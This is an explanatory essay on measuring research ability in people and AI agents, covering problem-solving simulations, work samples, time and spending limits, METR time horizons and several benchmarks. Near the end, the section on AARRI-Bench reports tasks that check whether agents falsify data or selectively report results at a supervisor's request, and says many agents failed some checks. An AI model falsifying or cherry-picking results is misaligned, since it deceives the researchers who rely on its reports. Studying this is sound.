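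The improvement also depends on how broadly researchers measure intelligence. Among 227 German university students, small-system scores improved the prediction of grades beyond a test of reasoning with figures, but not beyond a broad intelligence test. Hambrick and colleagues report that among 560 pupils in Luxembourg, the average correlation between problem solving and achievement fell from 0.39 to 0.15 after researchers controlled for reasoning, so problem solving then explained only about 2 per cent of the variance.

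By then the approach was already in wide use. PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds, tested problem solving in more than 40 countries in 2012. Its developers needed a large pool of items that would fit into a school timetable. They had pupils work out how to use simulated ticket machines, mobile phones and MP3 players.

### What the small systems leave out

Dörner and Funke objected that these tasks are not complex problems. The ticket machine task has a goal that everyone understands, and the situation doesn't get worse while the pupil thinks. They doubted that a business manager could solve problems by varying one thing at a time. In a real shirt factory, for example, advertising is useless if there are no shirts in stock, so someone who tests advertising by itself may wrongly conclude that it never works. Funke, who had helped develop MicroDYN, had earlier warned that minimal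 complex systems "run the danger of becoming minimal valid systems".

The small systems also leave out some of the behaviour Dörner wanted to study. He had found that people overwhelmed by a complex problem reflect less, act faster, take more risks and adopt sweeping hypotheses they hardly test. Another common failure in large simulations is drifting from one topic to another without finishing any. Researchers can't observe either pattern in a three-minute lemonade problem.

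Funke, Fischer and Holt added that a test with one simple solution strategy is easy to coach. A pupil who has memorised the strategy will score higher on MicroDYN, but may be no better at running a factory.

Greiff and his colleagues had answered most of these points before Dörner and Funke's article appeared. Greiff and Martin argued that the realistic simulations were appealing because of their face validity, meaning that they look like the real thing. If their scores have nothing in common except reasoning and knowledge, the simulations don't measure anything new, however realistic they look. A simulation can also be so complex that people guess, which adds noise to the scores. Greiff and Martin quoted Borsboom's definition of validity and admitted that nobody had yet shown that the ability exists or causes differences in the scores.

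A direct comparison in 2015 didn't settle the matter. Greiff's team gave German university students three small-system tests and one run of Tailorshop, and the small-system tests correlated more with each other than with Tailorshop. Funke, Fischer and Holt replied that three similar tests would correlate with each other whatever they measured. They also thought the team had scored Tailorshop badly, because its scores correlated only 0.24 with reasoning, while two earlier studies with similar statistical methods had found correlations of 0.76 and 0.86. In *Sometimes More is Too Much* (2017), Greiff, Stadler and colleagues answered that they had followed a scoring method recommended in papers Funke and Holt had co-written. Psychologists still had no agreed way to score Tailorshop after 30 years of research on it.

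Greiff's side has the stronger argument about a separate ability, since research with the realistic simulations never established one. But outside criteria give little support for using the small systems to measure complex problem solving. In the 2015 data, MicroDYN and Tailorshop predicted science grades about equally badly once the researchers controlled for reasoning (0.13 and 0.12, neither significant), though Greiff and colleagues agreed that school grades might not be the right criterion. Funke, Fischer and Holt cite correlations of 0.22 and 0.29 between Tailorshop and job performance ratings after controlling for reasoning. Performance on small systems was unrelated to the complexity of people's jobs and only weakly related to their income. These results come from different samples and criteria, so they only hint that realism helps.

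MicroDYN's one advantage as a test of research ability is that it tests whether people can design a controlled experiment by varying one thing at a time, a skill the eight-hour task requires only a little. But in MicroDYN every effect is simple, the measurements have no noise and another trial takes a few seconds.

### Work samples

Employers can avoid simulation by giving applicants a piece of the job. A welder joins two plates, or a programmer fixes a bug, and the employer judges the result. The eight-hour task would be a work sample for someone applying to be a machine-learning engineer.

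In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published an influential summary of how well 19 selection methods predict job performance. They estimated the validity of work samples at 0.54 and of intelligence tests at 0.51. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) lowered these estimates to 0.33 and 0.31. If work sample scores and job performance both follow bell curves, someone in the top half on the work sample has about a 68 per cent chance of being in the top half on the job when the validity is 0.54, and about a 61 per cent chance when it is 0.33.

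Most of the estimates fell because earlier researchers had corrected them too much. Employers have performance records only for the people they hired, whose test scores may vary less than those of all applicants. This narrowing, called range restriction, lowers the observed correlation between test scores and performance. Meta-analysts measured it in the few studies that had data on applicants, then applied the same correction to all the others. But most of the other studies had tested people already in the job, whom employers had usually hired on grounds other than the test. Sackett and colleagues calculated that the range of scores in such studies would normally have narrowed very little.

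For intelligence tests, the average observed correlation behind Schmidt and Hunter's figure was 0.28. Correcting for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings raised it to 0.36, and correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.51. Sackett and colleagues rejected the correction for range restriction and, after adding other studies, arrived at 0.31. In a 2005 meta-analysis of work samples by Roth and colleagues, 98 per cent of the studies were of current employees, so there was little range restriction to correct.

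Testing current employees causes another problem. Someone who has done a job for five years has practised the work sample for five years, so the correlation between test scores and job performance partly reflects experience that a new applicant doesn't have. Such studies show that good employees do well on a piece of their own job, but not that the test can identify people who will become good employees. A work sample also shows what people can do when they know they are being assessed, which may differ from how they usually work.

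It is still surprising that a sample of the actual job predicts performance hardly better than an intelligence test. The two seem to measure partly different things. Schmidt and Hunter put the correlation between them at 0.38, and if that is right, using both would give a validity of about 0.39, a modest gain given that work samples take more effort to set up and mark. These averages cover many kinds of work, so they don't show how well a work sample would predict performance in research, where good performance is harder to recognise.

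### Realism and repeatable scores

Realistic problems tend to give less repeatable scores partly because they take so long. In 50 minutes, a person can run one factory or try about ten small systems. Dividing the factory run into twelve monthly scores doesn't give twelve independent measurements, because each month depends on the ones before. As Funke, Fischer and Holt point out, a manager could set everything up perfectly in the first month and then do nothing for the rest of the year. Similarly, someone who finds the idle processor in the first hour of the eight-hour task has a faster script for the other seven, so the whole task yields roughly one measurement.

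Greiff and colleagues considered repeated Tailorshop runs impractical because they take too long and people learn from the first run. But the Berlin students completed two runs, and adding the scores made them more reliable. Testers can therefore get a fairly repeatable score on a realistic problem by testing for longer, at least when both problems simulate a shirt factory. The low correlations between different simulations suggest that measuring how well someone handles complex problems in general would take many more hours.

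Realistic simulations also let prior knowledge affect scores, but a test can be complex without being familiar. Süß and Kretzschmar gave 152 university students a forestry simulation called FSYS, with 85 variables and invented names for trees, pests and fertilisers. Students managed five forests for 50 simulated months. Their knowledge of real forestry did not correlate significantly with their scores (0.16), while reasoning correlated 0.34, the same as for Tailorshop. Earlier studies had found that FSYS predicted performance at work and in education beyond what general intelligence predicted. FSYS avoids Tailorshop's dependence on prior business knowledge, but each person still produces only one long run.

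The eight-hour task has realistic material and a simple goal, as do many AI benchmarks that score agents by a single number. Like Tailorshop, it lacks the vague goals of Lohhausen but has a score that anyone can compute. Repeated runs are easier with an AI agent than with a person, because the agent can start each run with no memory of the last.

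## What a time limit does to the score

Entrants in the eight-hour task might rank differently if it lasted two hours or two weeks. Someone who spends the first three hours measuring which parts of the script are slow will not have improved it by hour two, when an entrant who tries quick fixes may already be well ahead.

Psychologists distinguish speed tests from power tests. In a pure speed test, every item is easy, such as crossing out each letter "e" on a page, and the score is how many items people complete before time runs out. In a pure power test, the items get harder and people have as long as they like, so the score depends on how difficult an item they can solve. Most tests mix the two, so a test meant to measure power can also measure a good deal of speed.

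In 1951 Cronbach and Warrington devised a way to estimate how much a time limit changes what a test measures, by giving the same people two parallel versions, one timed and one untimed. Suppose each version has a reliability of 0.8. If the limit made no difference to the ranking, the timed and untimed scores would correlate 0.8. If they correlate only 0.6, the attenuation formula gives a true correlation of 0.75, so 44 per cent (1 − 0.75²) of the reliable variance in the timed scores comes from something the untimed version doesn't measure. Evaluators could try this with two scripts, allowing a day for one and a month for the other.

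A time limit can also make a test look more reliable than it is. Testers often estimate reliability by comparing people's scores on the odd-numbered and even-numbered items. On a speed test, someone who reaches item 41 gets 21 odd items and 20 even ones right. The halves agree almost perfectly, even if the same person would reach only item 30 tomorrow.

### Ideas that come late

Michael Wallach and Nathan Kogan made the best-known case for dropping time limits from creativity tests. In *Modes of Thinking in Young Children* (1965) they argued that children make unusual associations when they are relaxed and don't feel examined. They tested 151 fifth-graders one at a time, presented the tasks as games and set no time limit. The creativity scores correlated about 0.4 with each other on average but only about 0.1 with measures of intelligence, a clearer separation than earlier researchers had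 usually found. This fits the idea that time pressure had been making creativity scores depend more on intelligence. But Wallach and Kogan made the setting more relaxed as well as removing the time limit, so their result can't show which change mattered.

A 2012 study by Roger Beaty and Paul Silvia gives more direct evidence that stopping people early can cut off their more creative ideas. They gave 133 young adults ten minutes to list unusual uses for a brick, and judges rated the later ideas as more creative. The trend was weaker among people with high fluid intelligence (skill at reasoning about unfamiliar problems), whose early ideas were already good.

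If people's later ideas are more original, a time limit gives fast writers higher originality scores. Suppose each of a person's first five answers has a 2 per cent chance of being rare, each of the next five 10 per cent, and each of the five after that 20 per cent. A slow writer who has five answers when time runs out can expect 0.1 rare ones. A fast writer who has fifteen can expect 1.6, although the slow writer would have reached the same number with a longer limit.

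The effect may not carry over to scientific problems. Frederiksen and Ward's applicants wrote more answers when they had slightly more time, but the answers were no better. A few extra minutes on a written problem is also different from a few extra weeks on a research project, when people can run experiments and learn that their first idea was wrong.

### Scores against spending

An eight-hour limit barely constrains how much work an AI agent can do, because a tester can run ten copies at once or rent faster chips. Evaluators therefore often limit tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) or spending.

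Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, set out the options in *Metrics of Agent Ability* in July 2026. He describes each entrant by a curve that shows its score at each level of spending. The invented numbers below are for an agent and a person who each try to cut a script's running time. The person costs $150 an hour, and computing is free.

| Budget | Person's hours | Person's cut in running time | Agent's cut in running time |
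|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | 1 | 1% | 15% |
| $300 | 2 | 4% | 19% |
| $600 | 4 | 12% | 22% |
| $1,200 | 8 | 25% | 25% |
| $2,400 | 16 | 38% | 27% |

A tester who stops at $600 will report that the agent is nearly twice as good as the person, while one who stops at $2,400 will report that the person is much better. Both results are correct for the same agent and the same person.

Cunningham drew his curves with this pattern because he thinks it fits most tasks today. In two earlier benchmarks, RE-Bench and PaperBench, agents led at small budgets and people led at large ones. Cunningham and his colleague Manish Shetty use a model based on picking apples to explain why running an agent twice doesn't double the gain. If an agent can reach only the lower branches, it picks most of the low apples in its first run and has few left for the second, while a person with a ladder keeps picking at much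 the same rate.

The metrics in Cunningham's survey are different ways of summarising the curves. Here they are for the example, with straight lines drawn between the rows of the table:

| Metric | Question | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed expenditure | What does the agent score for $600? | 22 points |
| Score at practical plateau | Where does more money almost stop helping? | About 27 points |
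| Expenditure at fixed score | What does it cost the agent to score 25? | $1,200 |
| Returns to expenditure | What does the agent gain when $1,200 becomes $2,400? | 2 points |
| Expenditure-adjusted score | If a point is worth $50, what free score would be as good as using the agent at its best budget, $300? | 13 points |
| Binary time horizon (one task's part) | For $600, does the agent match a person's eight-hour score? | No |
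| Continuous time horizon | How long would a person need to match the agent's $600 score? | About 7 hours |
| Expenditure horizon | Up to what budget does the agent match or beat the person? | $1,200 |
| Expenditure saving | What is the most that using the agent saves? | About $620, at a score of 19 |
| Relative cost at fixed score | How many times more does a person cost for a score of 19? | About 3.1 |

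The choice between these metrics partly determines the answer. The relative cost is 3.1 at a score of 19, but would be 4.9 at a score of 15 and exactly 1 at a score of 25. It is the same at every score only if the person always needs the same multiple of the agent's budget, such as three times, which would make one curve a stretched copy of the other.

The expenditure horizon doesn't require a target score, but if the two curves meet at a shallow angle, a small error in either one moves the crossing a long way. Once agents beat people at every budget, there is no crossing to report, although the relative cost can still be calculated.

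The curves are also hard to measure, because people who expect to work for a week start differently from people who expect to work for a day. An entrant's score at hour two of an eight-hour test therefore isn't the score they would have got in a two-hour test. Cunningham recommends telling people and agents their budget and how they will be scored. He also wants the budget to include the cost of experiments, which examples like the one above leave out by treating computer time as free.

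### The expenditure horizon on a real problem

Cunningham, Shetty and two colleagues at METR tried the expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. To get a human curve, they interviewed two prolific contributors, whose answers implied about 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent improvement. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which they rounded to $2,500. They also had a language model estimate the effort behind recent contributions, and its figure was roughly similar. The researchers call all of these estimates highly uncertain.

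They then ran six agents on the March 2026 record, a training run of 85.56 seconds. After spending more than $10,000, the agents had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,000. At $2,500 per 1 per cent, a $3,000 horizon means that the agent and a person would each have cut the run by about 1.2 per cent, or roughly one second, for that money. Money an agent spent beyond its horizon would have bought more progress if spent on human work.

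Some of the apparent progress was luck. Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that keeps the fastest of many attempts will seem to improve even if none of its changes help. When the researchers reran the final versions, the gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, while those from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 remained. However, the researchers thought the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70 per cent of the best models' changes.

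The horizon depends on the problem's history as well as on the agent. It will be too short if other agents have already found the easy improvements. An agent trained on the same contest may make fast early progress that it could not repeat on an unfamiliar problem. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it trains its models on NanoGPT.

These results quickly became outdated. By November 2026, METR (2026) had judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because Mythos 5.2 did well on a limited-budget version of the speedrun.

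Budgets vary widely between evaluators. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a report from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes 153 runs by 18 models on a NanoGPT contest. Each run used eight high-end graphics processors, and some lasted eight days. According to Prime Intellect, Anthropic's internal test has a model optimise another model on an ordinary processor, and OpenAI's gives an agent one graphics processor for less than a day. If people overtake agents when given more time, such short tests favour agents over people. They may also hide differences between agents if the better one pulls ahead only on, say, the third day.

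A tight budget can have the opposite purpose. The UK AI Security Institute capped its agents at 2.5 million tokens because without the cap they succeeded too often for it to calculate a time horizon. The cap restores differences between agents' scores, but those differences partly reflect how efficiently the agents use tokens, much as a time limit makes a test score depend partly on speed.

### The time horizon

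A time horizon is a length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs an agent six times on each task, with enough tokens that more would make little difference, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

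P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

P is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h is the 50 per cent horizon. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and P is one half. The number β controls how fast P falls as tasks get longer.

For an agent with h = 8 hours and β = 0.6, a two-hour task is two doublings shorter than eight hours, so the exponent is −0.6 × 2 = −1.2 and P is 1/(1 + 0.30), or about 77 per cent. At the 80 per cent horizon, P is 0.8, so the odds of success are 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and dividing it by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings below eight hours, which is about 1.6 hours.

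The curve has only two parameters, so a change at one end also changes the other. If an agent gets better at very long tasks and no worse at anything else, the best-fitting curve may become flatter, with h = 9 and β = 0.5. The 50 per cent horizon has then risen by an hour, but the 80 per cent horizon has fallen to 1.3 hours. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original time-horizon paper, made this point for METR in January 2026 and warned against treating the 80 per cent figure as independent evidence.

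The original paper found that horizons doubled every six to seven months, growing three- or fourfold in a year. Kwa estimated that they grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, which would be a doubling every three and a half months. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were still improving rapidly in the abilities that matter for AI research, and that these abilities were getting harder to measure.

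The time limit for people affects these figures more than the limit for agents does. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that METR mostly stopped people at eight hours, encouraged them to drop tasks that were going badly, and averaged only the successful attempts. Suppose two people finish a task in four and six hours and a third runs out of time at eight. The geometric mean of the successes is 4.9 hours. If the third person would have finished in twelve hours, the mean for all three is 6.6 hours, so METR's method makes the task look a quarter shorter than it is. Kwa justifies leaving out failures by saying that people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's length.

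ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that counting failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because if every human time is too short by the same proportion, so is every model's horizon, and the growth from one model to the next is unchanged. The trend would be wrong if the error differed between short and long tasks, for example because METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for that without more data from METR.

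So the growth rate is better established than any one model's horizon, and at the top of the range METR's intervals are very wide. METR and Kwa also list several things that people wrongly read into the number:

- It isn't how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.
- It doesn't mean the agent has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.
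- It doesn't apply to all kinds of work. Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and research tasks.
- It doesn't match what an experienced employee can do in the same time. The tasks need little background, so a new hire or a freelance contractor is a fairer comparison.
- It doesn't mean people can hand over every shorter task. Some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds 98 per cent of the time. On the example curve that would mean tasks of about five minutes, although a two-parameter curve is a poor guide at that end.
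- Doubling it doesn't double the amount of work that agents can take over. An agent that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, which take people longer to fix.

### Best performance and ordinary performance

Even a perfectly measured time horizon would describe only what agents do under test conditions. Industrial psychologists call this maximal performance, as opposed to the typical performance that people show on an ordinary day. Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli compared the two in supermarket cashiers in 1988. They measured maximal performance by timing cashiers as they rang up standard trolleys of groceries as fast and accurately as they could, and typical performance from the speeds that the tills recorded during normal shifts.

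The correlation between the two speeds was only 0.14 among new cashiers and 0.32 among experienced ones. A manager who hired the fastest people on the trolley test would have gained little speed at the tills. Sackett and his colleagues explained that people perform at their maximum when they know someone is assessing them, agree to try their hardest, and have to keep it up only briefly. Ability then accounts for most of the differences between them, while on an ordinary shift differences in effort matter too.

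An eight-hour research test meets all these conditions. It can show what a person does in one intense day, but not whether that person will check a dull result carefully in the seventh month of a project. A longer limit would make the test somewhat more like ordinary work, because few people can work that intensely for weeks.

AI agents' test conditions also differ from their working conditions. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. For the same models at 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

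That gap is too large to ignore, but it is an imperfect measure of typical performance. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a general index of AI capability because METR had not measured them directly. Staff also choose which tasks to give an AI, and some of those tasks may be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Unlike the cashiers, who did the same job in both settings, the AIs had different tasks as well as different conditions, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from harder or vaguer work.

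### Timing people who use AI

Many researchers now work with AI, so an employer may care more about what a person and an agent achieve together than about either curve alone. An experiment could measure this by giving AI to some people and not to others, but METR has found such experiments increasingly difficult to run. METR (2026) reported in February that 30 to 50 per cent of the developers in its study had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The study therefore missed the tasks on which AI would have helped most. It also missed some of the developers who expected the most from AI, so it probably underestimated the benefit.

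Fixing the task and giving everyone an AI model avoids both problems. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud did this with a task very close to the eight-hour one. Participants had eight hours of active human time to make a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) run faster. Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 runs took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 runs reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up (8 ÷ 4.4).

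The pilot's great strength is random assignment, which kept participants from picking the model they thought would suit them or holding back the tasks they wanted help with. METR published the result as a research note, a format it uses for unpolished work that has gone through less review. The pilot tried out its method on a single script, and another script might give a very different ratio.

The 1.8 is a ratio of times, not scores. It compares two models, so it can't show how much either helps compared with working alone. When progress has nearly stopped, a small lead in score becomes a large lead in time. Suppose people using the older model had cut the running time by 58 per cent after five hours and by 60 per cent after eight. Another group that stayed two percentage points ahead would reach 60 per cent at hour five, a 1.6-fold speed-up. Setting the target at the four-hour score could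 give a different speed-up from the same runs.

Counting active human hours also leaves out the agents' costs. At $150 an hour, the 3.6 hours saved are worth $540. If the newer model used more than $540 of extra tokens and computing to save them, a laboratory short of money would not want it, though one short of researchers might.

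## Which tasks are chosen and how many are needed

The speed-up in METR's pilot might not hold for another script. Similarly, a score on one task might not predict performance on others, since someone who is excellent at speeding up training scripts may be mediocre at cleaning data.

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and three colleagues set out in 1972, splits the differences between scores into parts. Suppose Ana scores 80 on speeding up a script and 40 on cleaning a dataset, while Ben scores 50 on both. The average of all four scores is 55. Ana's average is 5 points above that, and the average for the script task is 10 points above it, so we expect her to score 70 on the script. She scored 80, and the extra 10 points are the person-by-task interaction, meaning that Ana is better at this task than her general level and its difficulty would suggest.

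When everyone does the same tasks, differences in difficulty don't affect the ranking, but the interaction does. The reliability of the ranking is then:

G = σ²p / (σ²p + σ²pt/n)

Here σ²p is the variance in people's general level, σ²pt is the variance from the interaction (including any leftover noise), and n is the number of tasks. G estimates how strongly scores on these tasks would correlate with scores on another n tasks of the same kind. The interaction term shrinks as n grows, because a person's lucky and unlucky tasks tend to cancel out.

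With σ²p = 1 and σ²pt = 4, one task gives a G of 0.20 and seven give 1/(1 + 4/7), or about 0.64. Reaching 0.80 takes sixteen tasks, because 4/n has to fall to 0.25. If each task lasts eight hours, testing one person takes 128 hours and costs $19,200 in wages at $150 an hour.

A ratio of four to one is realistic. Shavelson, Gao and Baxter analysed hands-on tests in schools and the American military in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (1993). In one study, pupils aged about 11 worked out which paper towel soaked up the most water, and whether sow bugs preferred damp or dry places. The last column shows the researchers' estimate of how many tasks a test would need for a G of about 0.80.

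| Test | Share of variance from person-by-task interaction | G with one task | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science experiments | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| School mathematics | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| California science assessment | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy machinist's mates | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine Corps riflemen | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

Trained raters agreed so closely that they added almost no error. The California assessment may have needed fewer tasks than the school experiments because it prescribed the steps, while the experiments left pupils to find their own procedure. The pupils also differed, so this explanation is uncertain. If it is right, open-ended research tests need more tasks than structured ones.

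Making the tasks more alike does not easily solve the problem. Pupils' success varied a good deal even between six "mystery boxes" whose contents they had to identify with the same batteries and bulbs. More similar tasks also cover less of the subject.

### Why repeated runs don't replace tasks

If an agent attempts one task a hundred times, n, the number of tasks in the formula, is still one. Repetition averages out only the part of the person-by-task interaction that changes from day to day. To measure that part, Shavelson and colleagues had 26 pupils do two experiments in May and again in October. The stable part of the interaction accounted for 32 per cent of the variance, and the part that changed with the occasion accounted for another 59 per cent. Differences in pupils' general level accounted for only 4 per cent, partly because nearly all of them scored well.

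One experiment on one day gave a G of 0.04. Based on the same figures, repeating that experiment on an unlimited number of days would raise G only to about 0.10, because the stable interaction would remain. Adding new experiments reduces both kinds of error. A reanalysis, *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, confirmed that the 1993 work had attributed to tasks some variation that came from the occasion. Repeated runs are therefore useful, especially for erratic agents, but they can't show how an agent would do on a different task.

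With few tasks, the better agent may score lower. Suppose one agent's general level is a full standard deviation above another's, and the variances are again 1 and 4. If errors follow a bell curve, the better agent will score higher about 83 per cent of the time on seven tasks and 92 per cent on sixteen. A test meant to measure how good an agent is, not only which agent is better, also has to allow for an unusually easy or hard set of tasks. If differences in difficulty add a variance of 2, the test needs 24 tasks to reach a reliability of 0.80.

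A large suite can still have too few tasks of the kind that matters. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of METR's earlier suite, counted only 14 tasks in the relevant range of lengths, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon significantly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) then enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, which tightened the estimates for the strongest models. Even with the larger suite, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra noted that the suite had far fewer very long tasks than short ones.

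### How tasks get into a suite

The formula also assumes the tasks are a random sample of the work the test is meant to cover. Two hundred script-timing tasks would give a very reliable score, but they are not a random sample of research tasks.

People who build suites usually need tasks that are self-contained, quick to run and easy for a program to score. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* compares this to searching under a streetlight. *Benchmarking real work*, a 2026 proposal for better sampling, calls a task "fuzzy" if its goal is unclear or success is hard to check. Long projects probably contain more fuzzy work than short ones, so the long tasks in a suite may be especially atypical. Models also tend to do best when they can check their own progress, and developers can train them on such tasks. Both effects would make benchmark scores overstate how well models handle long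 projects.

There is still little evidence for this bias. *Benchmarking real work* offers only anecdotes that models do worse on tasks that people grade by hand. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested whether simple properties of tasks explain where models do best and found little or no support, which its author attributed mostly to the method and the data. The suite it used has hardly any fuzzy tasks, so it is poorly suited to detecting an effect of fuzziness.

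Kinniment and colleagues gathered more direct evidence by adding such tasks in METR's November 2026 update. Models were weaker on tasks requiring judgment than on coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

The mix of tasks may also affect the apparent rate of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AIs as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

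Many benchmarks don't state clearly what their tasks are a sample of. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Roughly half tested an abstract quality such as "reasoning" without a clear, uncontested definition, and only half gave reasons to believe that they measured what they were supposed to. Thirty-eight per cent reused material from existing benchmarks or exams, which models may have memorised. Only 16 per cent used statistical tests to compare models, so some of the reported wins could be due to chance.

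Bean and colleagues turned these faults into a checklist that benchmark developers can use to show construct validity. Developers of a speed-up suite, for example, would have to say whether they meant to measure engineering or research, defend their choice of scripts, and test whether the leading agent's margin could be due to chance.

### ResearchGym

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) covers more of the research loop. An agent has to propose a new method, run experiments on it and revise it in light of the results. The researchers started with 1,387 papers that leading AI conferences had singled out in 2025. They used a language model and simple filters to remove theory papers and surveys, papers without public code or data, and papers whose experiments needed too much computing, which left 90. From these they picked five with tasks that a program could score and that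 left room for invention.

One of the five tasks is to teach a model new categories without making it forget the old ones. Another is to identify which moments in a series of measurements led to a model's prediction. For each task, the researchers kept the source paper's data, scoring script and earlier methods, but deleted the method the paper proposed. The best earlier method is the baseline the agent has to beat. The deleted method is the human reference solution, a rough upper limit that agents can exceed.

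The main agent, built on GPT-5, had 12 hours, $10 of model use and one graphics processor for each run. It could search the web, but only for material from before October 2024, and the researchers blocked 160 addresses connected with the papers.

The agent beat the baseline in one of 15 runs (three per task), on the task of explaining predictions. On that task it also beat the human reference on one of two measures, scoring 0.589 against 0.463. Its best score on the other measure was 0.525, below the baseline's 0.573. On average, the agent produced valid results for 26.5 per cent of the sub-tasks, which mostly repeat a method on other data or in other settings.

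Garikaparthi and colleagues also report each score as a fraction of the human reference, which can make a weak result look close to human level. On the forgetting task, the agent's best run scored 0.94, but submitting the baseline unchanged would have scored about 0.99.

The researchers then looked for the cause of the failures. Giving the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10 didn't help. They also told the agent the main idea behind the deleted method. On the forgetting task, the agent implemented the idea faithfully but reached an accuracy of only 78.5, below the baseline's 86.8. On another task, the program that should have generated training data never produced any. Carrying out an idea seems to have been a bigger obstacle than finding one, though the agent's own ideas also lacked variety. In more than 20 runs on the forgetting task, every method was a version of the same approach.

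Five tasks are too few to estimate how often an agent like this would succeed. If the 15 runs were independent, one success would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2 to 32 per cent. The uncertainty is greater still because three runs share each task. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models are much stronger. Every question in the suite comes from a successful paper, so, as with the eight-hour task, somebody has already shown that it has a good answer.

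### Testing integrity

In *Act As a Real Researcher*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested a part of research that performance scores don't measure. Their AARRI-Bench has 82 tasks based on the work of a research intern, and several of them check whether an agent notices or resists misconduct. In one, a supervisor asks the agent to change an accuracy of 0.71 to 0.85 because the hypothesis predicts it. In another, the agent reviews a paper whose results all end in the same digit, a sign that someone made them up.

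Almost every agent missed the repeated digit and criticised smaller flaws instead. Only 8 of 20 combinations of model and scaffold passed every check in the supervisor task. The other 12 did not necessarily falsify the data, because failing any one check means failing the task. The best combination overall, Claude Opus 4.7 with the simple scaffold Mini-SWE-Agent, passed 68.3 per cent of the tasks.

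In a third task, the head of a project wants to report only the one significant result out of twelve, with p = 0.031. If the twelve experiments were independent and there were no real effects to find, there would be a 31 per cent chance of at least one result that strong. A common correction for twelve tests lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0042, so the result is no longer significant. But the agent's instructions mention the corrected threshold and describe the omission as selective reporting, so the task is a weak test of whether an agent would notice the problem unprompted.

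Wang and colleagues used pattern matching rather than AI judges to keep scores reproducible, but concede that this made the scoring less robust. A sound refusal might fail if its wording is unexpected. Almost every task takes an agent less than ten minutes, so the suite doesn't test whether an agent stays careful over a long project.

Contributors to this suite based their tasks on difficulties they had met when using AI agents for research, so the score probably underestimates how well agents would do an intern's ordinary work. Task selection in most other suites probably has the opposite effect.

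Even 82 tasks don't separate similar agents well. Opus 4.7 scored 64.6 per cent with a more elaborate scaffold, succeeding on three fewer tasks than with the simple one. Each combination of model and scaffold tried each task once, so a gap this small could easily be luck, although Wang and colleagues suggest that simpler scaffolds suit strong models better.

### Sampling from real work

Instead of inventing fuzzy tasks, evaluators could collect them from people's jobs. *Benchmarking real work* sets out a procedure for software engineers and researchers:

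1. Before starting a job, an engineer saves a copy of the code and writes down roughly what the job is meant to achieve.
2. After the engineer finishes, an AI model expands the note into full instructions and drafts conditions for grading, which a person checks.
3. An agent attempts the job from the saved copy.
4. An AI model grades the result against the conditions, or the engineer decides whether it could have replaced their own work.

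The engineer has just done the job, so grading should take less than 5 per cent of the time that the job and its preparation took, or under 24 minutes for eight hours of work. The proposal's rough target is to spend no more on grading a task over its lifetime than on getting its human baseline, which allows about 20 gradings.

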